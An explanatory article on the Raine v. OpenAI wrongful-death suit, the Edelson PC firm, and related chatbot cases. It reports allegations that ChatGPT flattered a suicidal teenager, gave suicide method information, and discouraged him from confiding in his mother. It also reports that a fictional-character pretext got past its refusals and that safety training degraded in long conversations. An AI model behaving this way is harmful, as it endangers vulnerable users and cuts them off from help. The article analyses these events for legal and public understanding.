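# Edelson PC and Raine v. OpenAI: the lawsuit over ChatGPT and a teenager's suicide

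## Edelson PC: the firm, its record and its cases against AI companies

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame. Edelson PC, a Chicago firm that became known for suing technology companies over privacy, represents the parents.

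### How a plaintiffs' firm works

Edelson PC mainly represents people who sue companies. It works on contingency, so clients pay nothing unless the case brings in money, and the firm then takes a share. The firm covers the costs of investigators, experts and its own lawyers' time upfront, and recovers none of them if it loses. Its usual share of a settlement was 25 percent in 2015, according to *Jay Edelson, The Class-Action Lawyer Who May Be Tech’s Least Friended Man*, a New York Times profile of the firm's founder reposted by Consumer Watchdog.

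The firm built its business on class actions, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. A judge must first certify the class, which means agreeing that the claims are alike enough to handle together. Class actions are attractive because several American privacy statutes set a penalty of hundreds or thousands of dollars per violation, which is too little to pay for one person's lawyer but adds up to an enormous sum across millions of users. Companies therefore try to get the case dismissed or block certification, and they usually start considering a settlement once a judge certifies the class. Many also put arbitration clauses in their terms of use, so that customers give up the right to join a class. Edelson once responded to AT&T's clause by filing several dozen separate arbitrations, at considerable expense, but AT&T kept the clause.

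Raine, by contrast, is an individual injury suit. It concerns one death, with its own evidence about what the chatbot wrote and what else was happening in the boy's life, and the Raines have to prove that the product caused the harm. Courts can group such suits for efficiency, as California has done with lawsuits against OpenAI despite Edelson PC's opposition, but each family keeps its own claim. Jay Edelson told Lawdragon (2026), a legal trade publication, that cases on unsettled law are hard to value and that he understands why other firms avoid them.

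Most class actions and individual suits settle. A trial can leave the plaintiffs with nothing or the company with a ruinous verdict, and appeals add years. In *Declaration of Schuyler Ufkes in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Approval*, Ufkes (2023), an associate at the firm, told an Illinois court under oath how a class action against the restaurant chain Wendy's settled. Talks began more than four years after the suit did and ended in agreement after a thirteen-hour mediation. He said the plaintiffs accepted to avoid "the uncertainty and delay that years of additional litigation would bring". A judge must approve a class settlement, while an individual one can stay confidential. In either case the company normally admits nothing, so the size of a settlement is better evidence of the risk both sides saw than of what the company did.

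Each of these suits starts with a complaint, which states the plaintiffs' allegations before anyone has tested them. Lawyers write it to persuade, choose which messages to quote, and often have to plead facts about the inside of a company before they have seen its records. The defendant files an answer admitting or denying the allegations, and the two sides then demand documents and testimony from each other. A judge's refusal to dismiss the complaint is an early win for the plaintiffs, but it establishes little about the facts, because the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only that the law might offer a remedy if they are.

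### The firm and its laboratory

Jay Edelson began his career defending class actions at a large firm and disliked it. He formed his first practice, Blim & Edelson, in 2000. Lawdragon's *Lawyer Limelight*, an interview with him, describes it as the predecessor of Edelson PC, which dates from 2007. Some of his early cases were about contaminated pet food and toys with lead paint. He moved into technology cases because new business models kept conflicting with old statutes and few established plaintiffs' firms were paying attention.

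Edelson says he is not a technologist, so he hired people who were. In 2015 the firm's investigative team consisted of three lawyers and a computer analyst, who looked for grounds to sue companies. The Consumer Watchdog repost describes a team meeting that February. Shawn Davis, a former network security analyst, projected code that he took as evidence that Facebook was storing digitised images of its users' faces. One lawyer asked why they should not start with a smaller company. A colleague replied that a rival firm would then steal the idea and sue Facebook first.

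Edelson told Lawdragon that the day the lab's team pitched the Facebook case, it also proposed suing the makers of casino-style phone apps, and he refused because he assumed players lost $10 or $20. Young associates came back with evidence of people who had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those suits have since produced more than $651 million in settlements, by Edelson PC's count.

Other investigations began with consumer devices. Roberts (2019), in *Big Tech Vs. Big Privacy Lawsuits*, reported that the firm won $3.75 million from a Canadian company after discovering that the company's app-controlled sex toy secretly recorded how often people used it. The firm also gives its research to state attorneys general, who can sue under state consumer law where arbitration clauses would stop a class action, and takes a consultant's fee or a share of any settlement. For the chatbot cases, Edelson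 PC advertises an in-house AI lab that systematically tests safety protocols and reverse-engineers AI systems. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the lab's work contributed to any particular complaint.

### Four cases and what became of them

The Facebook suit was brought under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and lets individuals sue for $1,000 or more per violation. Facebook had used such scans to suggest names for people in photographs. The firm and its co-counsel won certification of a class of Illinois users, and Facebook settled shortly before trial. The judge, James Donato, found a first offer of $550 million too low and approved $650 million in February 2021, with at least $345 for each person who filed a claim. Facebook shut down the face-recognition system later that year. Lawdragon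 mistakenly calls the $650 million settlement a verdict.

*Spokeo v. Robins* produced a legal rule instead of a large payment. Thomas Robins said that Spokeo, a search engine for information about people, had published false details about him, and he sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on the accuracy of consumer reports. Spokeo argued that he had lost nothing and so had no standing, the legal right to bring a case in federal court. In 2016 the Supreme Court said that an intangible harm can be enough for standing, but that the harm must be concrete and a bare breach of a statute's procedures will not always qualify. It set aside the ruling in Robins's favour and told the appeals court to look again, and that court sided with him a second time in 2017. Edelson PC presents the 2016 decision as a landmark win that rejected any need to allege "real world" harm, which is a generous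 reading. In 2021, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court tightened the test and denied standing to thousands of people whose credit files contained errors that no outsider had seen.

The largest figure in the firm's record is $925 million, from a case against ViSalus, a seller of weight-loss products. In 2019 an Oregon jury found that ViSalus had made about 1.85 million recorded marketing calls without proper consent, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act sets minimum damages of $500 per call. In October 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states left the finding of liability standing but vacated the decision to uphold the damages, and told the trial judge to consider whether so large a total violated the company's right to due process. The firm still advertises the figure as the largest jury verdict in a privacy case without mentioning the appeal, and the figure does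 not show how much the class collected.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book, and a judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Two other firms led the class. Edelson PC served as Publishers' Coordination Counsel, the title given in its *Curriculum Vitae* of its founder, and represented the interests of publishers who held rights in the same books. One page of the firm's website says "we secured" the settlement. Edelson PC (2026), a May account of its AI suits, describes the firm only as "part of the team" and still calls the settlement "proposed".

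### The totals, and the critics

The firm's overall totals have the same problem. In 2015 Edelson claimed more than $1 billion in settlements, which the Times found difficult to confirm because many of the agreements were private. The résumé that Ufkes filed in 2023 puts the total at over $45 billion, for cases in which the firm served as lead counsel "or as part of a broader leadership structure". The founder's current *Curriculum Vitae* lists more than $5 billion as lead counsel and, separately, more than $45 billion in recoveries that the firm "assisted".

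Three items, totaling $44.5 billion, are enough to account for almost all of the larger sum. The firm "contributed" to the $26 billion national opioid settlement. In the $13.5 billion wildfire settlement with the utility PG&E, it was counsel to one member of an eleven-person committee of claimants. The other $5 billion is credit that banks restored to homeowners whose credit lines they had frozen, which is valuable but is not money paid out. The smaller sum, also $5 billion, is more useful for judging the firm, although Edelson gives no breakdown of it and, according to a footnote to his list of cases, some wildfire judgments are still open to appeal. Even so, the firm's role in the Facebook and casino cases alone would put it among the more successful privacy practices in the country.

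Technology executives have long held a low opinion of such practices. For a 2015 profile of Edelson, the Times asked Sam Altman, whom Edelson sued ten years later, to sum up the industry's view of him. Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said it regarded Edelson as "a leech tarted up as a freedom fighter". In the same profile, reposted by Consumer Watchdog, Michael Rhodes, a lawyer who had defended Facebook and Sony against the firm, said that Edelson finds a "legal gotcha with a big number" attached and invites the company to pay him instead of litigating. Other critics say class-action lawyers earn millions while their clients get cheques for cents.

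Edelson defends his work by saying he acts as a sort of private attorney general who forces companies to drop their worst practices. He can point to changes such as Netflix's agreement to strip names from the rental histories of customers who cancel. Rhodes's charge has some force against suits like Robins's, where the client could show little loss and the statute set the damages, but much less against a suit over a death. The firm also works for public officials, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Roberts that campaign contributions could influence the attorneys general who hire such firms. Edelson's firm had made several $10,000 donations in Illinois, including to the sitting attorney general. Edelson replied that it backs politicians who "care about the same issues we do". Fitzpatrick thought forced arbitration was the greater harm.

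### The other AI cases

Edelson used to reuse a successful legal theory in suit after suit, first over text messages and then over online video, and it has filed a similar series of suits over chatbots. In December 2025 the firm filed *First County Bank v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court. The bank is the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself, as Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reported. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions for months and told him that his mother was watching him. It also names Altman and Microsoft as defendants, and accuses Microsoft of approving the 2024 release of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Axios' *OpenAI,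 Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) described the suit as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party.

Some of the evidence is public because Soelberg posted hours of video of his chats. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that the chatbot tells him in the videos that he is not mentally ill and affirms that people are conspiring against him. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and did not address the merits of the case. The firm's May 2026 account of its cases lists no ruling or settlement in this one.

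The firm filed two more suits in the spring of 2026, and the same account gives no outcome for either. In March it sued Google on behalf of the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide. The father alleges that the chatbot Gemini drew his son into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. In April the firm sued OpenAI on behalf of Jane Doe, who alleges that her former partner used ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her as part of a stalking campaign. According to her complaint, OpenAI's system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" content and deactivated his account, but a human reviewer restored it. She also alleges that the company never followed up on her abuse report. Edelson PC says that prosecutors charged the man with four felonies and that he was later found incompetent to stand trial.

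The largest group of cases concerns Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia where Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people on 10 February 2026, two at home and six at a school, before taking her own life. On 29 April the firm filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco for victims and their families. OpenAI admits that it banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police, and that she opened a second one. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs also allege that safety staff saw a credible threat and urged the company to warn the Canadian authorities, and that its leaders overruled them. The firm gives the number of staff as about twelve on its website, while McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports a claim about two reviewers. OpenAI says it concluded at the time that the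 threat did not meet its threshold for calling the police.

The litigation has since extended beyond the firm. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more suits in September, and the province's premier blamed them on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia itself sued on 21 September, according to the Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that a Vancouver firm, Rice Parsons Leoni and Elliott, filed dozens of the cases.

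OpenAI first argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the suits. In November it asked the judge to dismiss all 41, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

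On 3 December 2026 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed and ordered most of them released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, covers ChatGPT. Her order does not decide whether OpenAI owed the people of Tumbler Ridge a warning.

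## What the complaint says happened, and OpenAI's account

Readers in distress can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or ask local health services elsewhere for a crisis line.

### From homework to 11 April

The Raines learned what their son had been writing to ChatGPT when they searched his devices after his death. Their lawyers quote the chats at length in the original *Complaint* (2025), which Edelson PC wrote with the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group in Washington. The complaint's chronology is the parents' version of events, and OpenAI objects that the lawyers quoted the chats selectively.

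Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. He also asked it about universities and about California's rules for new drivers. In late autumn he told it that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could kill himself if something went terribly wrong, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts. His parents allege that a person he trusted might have responded with concern and urged him to get professional help.

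By January 2025, they say, ChatGPT was giving him detailed information about suicide methods and only sometimes adding crisis resources. Some of its replies were more careful. On 10 March it told him that what he described was suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". When he said he would kill himself that night, it responded to each message by gently suggesting that he seek help, then continued the conversation.

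The parents allege four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. After the second, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of a visible injury and asked whether anyone would notice. ChatGPT told him what clothing would cover it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark and that she had said nothing. After the third, ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, he described a difficult talk with his mother, and ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

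Minutes later, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and added: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." In the same exchange, ChatGPT offered to think through whom he might tell in person. The passage is still the most damaging in the complaint, because Adam had proposed something that might have brought help and the chatbot argued against it.

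On 6 April, according to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed his plan for his death admiringly. When he wrote that he did not want his parents to blame themselves, it told him he did not owe them survival and offered to help write a letter. The lawyers date that exchange to five days before his death in one passage and to 10 April in another. In the early hours of 11 April he sent a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT answered his technical questions about it, and kept answering after he said what it was for. His mother found him a few hours later.

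### Four features of GPT-4o

The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o rather than a single bad answer. They argue that the design made their son so dependent on ChatGPT that by spring its replies influenced him more than his family did.

The lawyers begin with memory, a feature that saves details from one chat and uses them in later ones. OpenAI switched it on by default, and Adam left it on. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT built up a profile of his beliefs and tastes and shaped its replies to fit, so it seemed to understand him better than any person could. Its last reply mentioned a date in August that he had earlier given for his death, although ChatGPT could also have taken the date from earlier in the same conversation. The lawyers also allege that the memory held his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". If so, ChatGPT could have used what it had stored to make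 its replies more cautious as well as more personal.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's human-like expressions of empathy turned that familiarity into attachment. ChatGPT wrote in the first person, told Adam it was there for him, and said that his brother knew only what Adam chose to show him, while ChatGPT had seen everything. The lawyers argue that teenagers find it especially hard to tell such phrases from real care.

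The complaint also discusses sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when that is harmful. On this account, a chatbot that a boy already trusts more than his family will confirm his despair. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was describing an update that it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, and soon withdrew. It shows that the company could release a sycophantic model, but the chats themselves are better evidence of how the earlier version behaved.

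The lawyers say GPT-4o favoured replies that prolonged the conversation. It would express concern, answer the question, and invite Adam to say more. His use grew from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family filed in October 2025, gives two peak figures, more than 650 messages a day and more than 300. These are probably compatible, since the larger includes ChatGPT's messages and the smaller counts only Adam's.

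The boy's use could have grown because the chatbot encouraged dependence, or because his crisis was worsening and he felt unable to tell anyone else. If OpenAI ran internal experiments on how these features affect time spent on ChatGPT, the results would be better evidence than one user's totals.

### What the moderation system detected

OpenAI's moderation system automatically scores how likely messages and images are to contain self-harm or other flagged content. The lawyers report that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

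An alert set at 90 percent would therefore have triggered 23 times and missed 94 percent of the flagged messages. At 50 percent, it would have triggered 181 times and caught nearly half. Neither setting would have caught the photograph Adam sent on his last night, which scored 0 percent. The lawyers say the system had recognised his injuries in earlier photographs, and months of conversation made the meaning of the last one obvious. A classifier that scores each image alone cannot use that history. OpenAI has since described training ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation.

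A low threshold produces more false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 raises 100,000 false alarms for every billion messages, far too many for people to read carefully. But the threshold can depend on the response. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, so 50 percent or less might be enough. Alerting a parent or a human reviewer calls for more certainty, and even the strictest setting would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to do it. The lawyers do not say when the first of the 23 came, which affects whether anyone could have acted in time.

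The parents also allege that no score led the system to end a conversation, notify them or send Adam to human help. If that is right, lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 percent would have recorded 181 alarms instead of 23 without changing ChatGPT's replies to him. The lawyers contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the text of a book. Their examples show ChatGPT declining requests, not closing conversations, but the parents say it should also have refused when Adam asked about suicide methods.

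The complaint doesn't make clear where the scores came from. It says OpenAI's systems recorded them "in real-time", but the lawyers wrote it before OpenAI had to hand over internal records. Outside developers can also use the moderation tool, so the lawyers may have run the chats through it themselves. If they did, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, and the company's own logs would be needed to establish what it actually detected.

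ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and Adam mentioned it 213 times. A word count does not separate encouragement from referrals to help, so the difference alone does not show that ChatGPT pressed the subject on him. The sample reply to a suicidal user in OpenAI's guidelines contains the word twice, once in "suicide hotline" and once in the name of the national lifeline. If ChatGPT had used that wording 100 times, it would account for 200 of the mentions. The remaining 1,075 could include warnings, neutral explanations or what the parents allege.

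### The launch, and what the tests missed

The Raines trace these failures to the spring of 2024. They allege that Altman learned Google would unveil its new Gemini model on 14 May and moved the launch of GPT-4o, planned for later in the year, to 13 May. According to press reports their lawyers rely on, OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The Raines allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

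Some of this evidence is only loosely related to Adam's death. The OpenAI team that later called the process "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, which is different from checking how a model talks to a depressed teenager. Eleven months also passed between the launch and his death, and OpenAI could have run more tests during that time.

Test results that OpenAI published in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, are more useful to the parents. They show how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. It had a perfect score in tests with one question and one answer, but its success rate fell to 73.5 percent in tests with several exchanges in one conversation. The parents' lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally checked the model almost entirely with single questions. If they are right, the kind of test mattered more than how long OpenAI spent testing, because a longer round of single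 questions would have produced the same score.

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*, which the amended complaint quotes. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. The post did not say that this happened to Adam, or when OpenAI had found out about the problem. The Raines' lawyers treat the post as an admission of a known defect. They also call its explanation a distraction, because they say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

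### Did OpenAI loosen its rules?

They say the explanation distracts from a change in OpenAI's written rules. Ostrovsky (2025) reported the new allegation in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, published by Time magazine on 23 October, a day after the family filed it. In the amended complaint, the family alleges that OpenAI weakened its instructions on self-harm twice, on 8 May 2024 and 12 February 2025, to keep users talking. A news alert about the filing, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes this as a shift from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

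The earliest rules are guidelines from July 2022. The later ones are versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

| Version | Harmful requests about self-harm | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | The passage reproduced in the amended complaint gives no separate instruction |
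| May 2024 Model Spec | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm"; the sample reply refuses a question about methods | Listen, encourage the user to seek support, give crisis resources; "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 Model Spec | The same sentence, and a longer refusal of the same question; always advise immediate help if danger is imminent | Longer guidance on empathy and support; "should never change or quit the conversation" |

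The lawyers are right that the approach changed. The 2022 guidelines called for a flat refusal, and later versions called for the model to continue the conversation. But the lawyers overstate the old rule when they say it barred any discussion of suicide. It covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a boy who writes that he feels nothing is not obviously asking for that.

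Their account of the February 2025 change is weaker. They say OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and merely told the model to take extra care. The text that OpenAI (2025) published has the prohibition under its own heading, "Do not encourage self-harm", and neither users nor developers can override it. The section about extra care also contains the rule against helping with crimes, which requires the model to refuse, so being in that section did not make a rule optional. The amended complaint acknowledges the prohibition but says OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

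The lawyers also blame the rushed launch for contradictory rules that required the model to refuse requests about suicide but barred it from asking users what they intended. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) encouraged clarifying questions when a request was unclear. The ban on asking about intent appears in the February 2025 version, under illicit behaviour.

A better argument for the parents is that the instruction never to quit the conversation made the prohibition harder to keep. The two are compatible in principle, since in the sample reply from February 2025 the model refuses to discuss methods and then offers to listen. But over hundreds of messages, a model trained to stay in the conversation might well break the prohibition, which is close to what OpenAI conceded in August. The lawyers cite an open letter from September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to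 any suicidal message by saying that it is not human and directing the user to people who can help.

Two facts limit how much the documents can prove. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form and intended it as guidance for the people who produce training data, so publishing it did not immediately "reprogram" ChatGPT. The parents also say ChatGPT began discussing suicide methods in January 2025, before the second change, so that change could have made matters worse but could not have started those discussions. By the parents' own account, many of the replies their son received broke every version of the written rules.

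### OpenAI's account, and what the chat logs can settle

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. The company argued that Adam broke its terms of use, and it also made five factual points.

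OpenAI says ChatGPT directed the teenager to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* (Silberling, 2025) gives the period as roughly nine months, somewhat longer than the seven months of regular use in the complaint. The parents accept that ChatGPT sometimes made referrals but call them perfunctory. The two sides disagree about how often ChatGPT made them and what else it said around them. A hundred referrals is about one for every four flagged messages, and a referral is a poor safeguard when followed by the information he had asked for.

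OpenAI also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so his parents can hardly dispute that he said it. They can argue that a history of suicidal thoughts made him the kind of user who needed protection.

According to OpenAI's answer, Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he had obtained detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI service and at least one website. That weakens the claim that ChatGPT was the only place he could have learned what he knew, but it does not address the allegations about his mother, the letter or his last night.

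OpenAI's fourth point is that he evaded the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character. The chats in the complaint partly support this. On 21 March ChatGPT resisted a question and offered crisis resources, but answered once he said it was for a character. However, ChatGPT had suggested that excuse shortly before, by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. By 11 April he had dropped the pretence, and ChatGPT thanked him for being honest.

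OpenAI also says that Adam repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and, by his own account, they ignored him. The complaint describes one such moment, when he tried to show his mother the injury. It alleges that ChatGPT's response deepened his sense that she did not see him, and that within days it advised him against confiding in her.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day as the answer, OpenAI said that the chats in the original complaint "require more context" and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added on 17 December that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that the court would decide what becomes public. The last exchange shows how context can matter. The original complaint's transcript ends after ChatGPT tells Adam that he is tired and not weak, but the amended version adds that ChatGPT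 then asked him to talk "before you lean into anything final". His parents' lawyers read that as another attempt to keep him engaged, while OpenAI could present it as an attempt to stop him.

The full logs could settle how many referrals ChatGPT made, when it made them, and whether it then answered the question anyway. They could show how often Adam claimed to be writing fiction, whether ChatGPT usually suggested that idea first, and whether its replies got worse as conversations got longer. They would also show whether it encouraged him to confide in his family more often than it discouraged him.

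The chat logs cannot show whether the people around Adam Raine missed or ignored his signals, because the logs contain only his side of those encounters. His browsing history would be better evidence of what he read elsewhere. Evidence of why OpenAI changed its rules, and of what its staff knew about long conversations before April 2025, would have to come from the company's emails and test results.

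No transcript can show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had refused to discuss methods in January or had told him to go to his mother in March. By his own account, he had lived with suicidal thoughts for about five years, and he died after using ChatGPT regularly for seven months. Both facts are consistent with ChatGPT having increased the danger to a vulnerable boy, but neither shows by how much. The two sides will probably need psychiatric experts to argue that point.

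## The legal claims and the defences to them

The original *Complaint* and the *First Amended Complaint* contain the same seven legal claims. Matthew and Maria Raine bring the wrongful death claim for their own loss. They bring the other six as Adam's successors in interest, which means they pursue claims he could have brought himself.

### Seven counts

| Count | What the Raines must show | What they could recover |
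|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict product liability, design defect | GPT-4o had a defective design, which was a substantial factor in the harm | Adam's losses and suffering before his death; punitive damages |
| 2. Strict product liability, failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or could have known | As count 1 |
| 3. Negligence, design | A reasonably careful company would have designed the model differently | As count 1 |
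| 4. Negligence, failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned users and parents | As count 1 |
| 5. Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice cost Adam money | A refund of his subscription; court orders |
| 6. Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful conduct caused the death | The parents' loss of companionship and support; funeral costs |
| 7. Survival action | Adam could have brought the first five claims had he lived | As count 1 |

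The complaint does not state an amount of damages, because California forbids plaintiffs to do so in injury and death cases. The parents can recover damages for lost companionship but not for grief. They can seek punitive damages only through the claims they bring in Adam's place. The seventh count mostly repeats the first five.

The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whom the lawyers intend to name once they identify them. Altman faces every count except unfair competition. Running a company does not make an executive liable for its wrongs, so the lawyers must prove that he took part in them himself. They allege that he brought the launch forward and overruled safety staff. The same allegation supports the claim for punitive damages. California allows these only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company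 pays them only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it.

The unfair competition count would bring in little money, since Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus from at least January 2025 and the refund at $20 a month would be about $80. The court orders sought under it matter far more. The parents want OpenAI to verify ages, require parental consent for minors, refuse questions about suicide methods in a way users cannot get around, end such conversations automatically, tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, and submit to quarterly audits. Under the same count, they also ask for the deletion of models and training data built from minors' conversations without safeguards. That order could affect models well beyond GPT-4o, but the lawyers left it out of their final list of requests.

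The lawyers cite other California statutes to argue that OpenAI's practices were unlawful. Section 401 of the Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Section 2903 of the Business and Professions Code bars anyone without a licence from practising psychology, which the lawyers argue ChatGPT did by using open-ended questions and "clinical empathy". They also cite section 124260 of the Health and Safety Code, which generally requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives counselling.

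The criminal statute is a poor fit because its word "deliberately" describes a state of mind, and OpenAI's managers did not know Adam. A weakness of the licensing argument is that the complaint defines psychotherapy broadly enough to cover an advice columnist or a thoughtful friend. But the Raines' lawyers can still argue that OpenAI's conduct was "unfair", since a practice may be unfair if it undercuts the policy behind a statute without breaking it.

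### Two tests for a defective design

The Raines rely on both tests for design defect that the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

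The shift in the burden of proof helps the parents because OpenAI holds the test results and data on how people use ChatGPT, and because OpenAI loses if the evidence on risks and benefits is evenly balanced. The parents still carry the burden throughout on the negligence counts.

Under the consumer expectations test, the Raines argue that nobody expects a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then give him suicide instructions, or expects its safety features to "degrade" in normal use. OpenAI could answer with *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the California Supreme Court reserved this test for products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors would need experts to explain how a language model behaves after hundreds of messages, but they could decide for themselves whether a homework tool should discourage a boy from confiding in his mother. The test therefore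 suits claims about ChatGPT's worst replies better than claims about its memory feature or moderation thresholds.

### Should ChatGPT have ended the conversation?

The lawyers allege, among other defects, that ChatGPT did not automatically end conversations about self-harm. Under *Barker*, a jury considers how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users.

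The danger is as grave as it could be, but its likelihood is harder to establish. The amended complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die by suicide. He extrapolated the figure from global suicide rates, so it does not measure how many of those deaths ChatGPT contributed to.

The feasibility and cost of a safer design favour the parents. OpenAI already had its moderation system, and closing a chat when a score passes a threshold is simple engineering. The parents' lawyers also compare this with ChatGPT's refusals over copyright, which supports their argument that a safer design was feasible.

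Cutting off a conversation about suicide can do more harm than refusing to provide copyrighted song lyrics, because a suicidal person may lose the only conversation they are having. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company trained ChatGPT not to cut off such conversations because users find it jarring.

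OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a rule ending all of those conversations prevented a tenth of the deaths in Altman's estimate, or 150 a week. It would still cause more deaths than it prevented if more than one extra person died for every 8,000 it cut off. No one knows either rate, and under *Barker* that uncertainty weakens OpenAI's defence.

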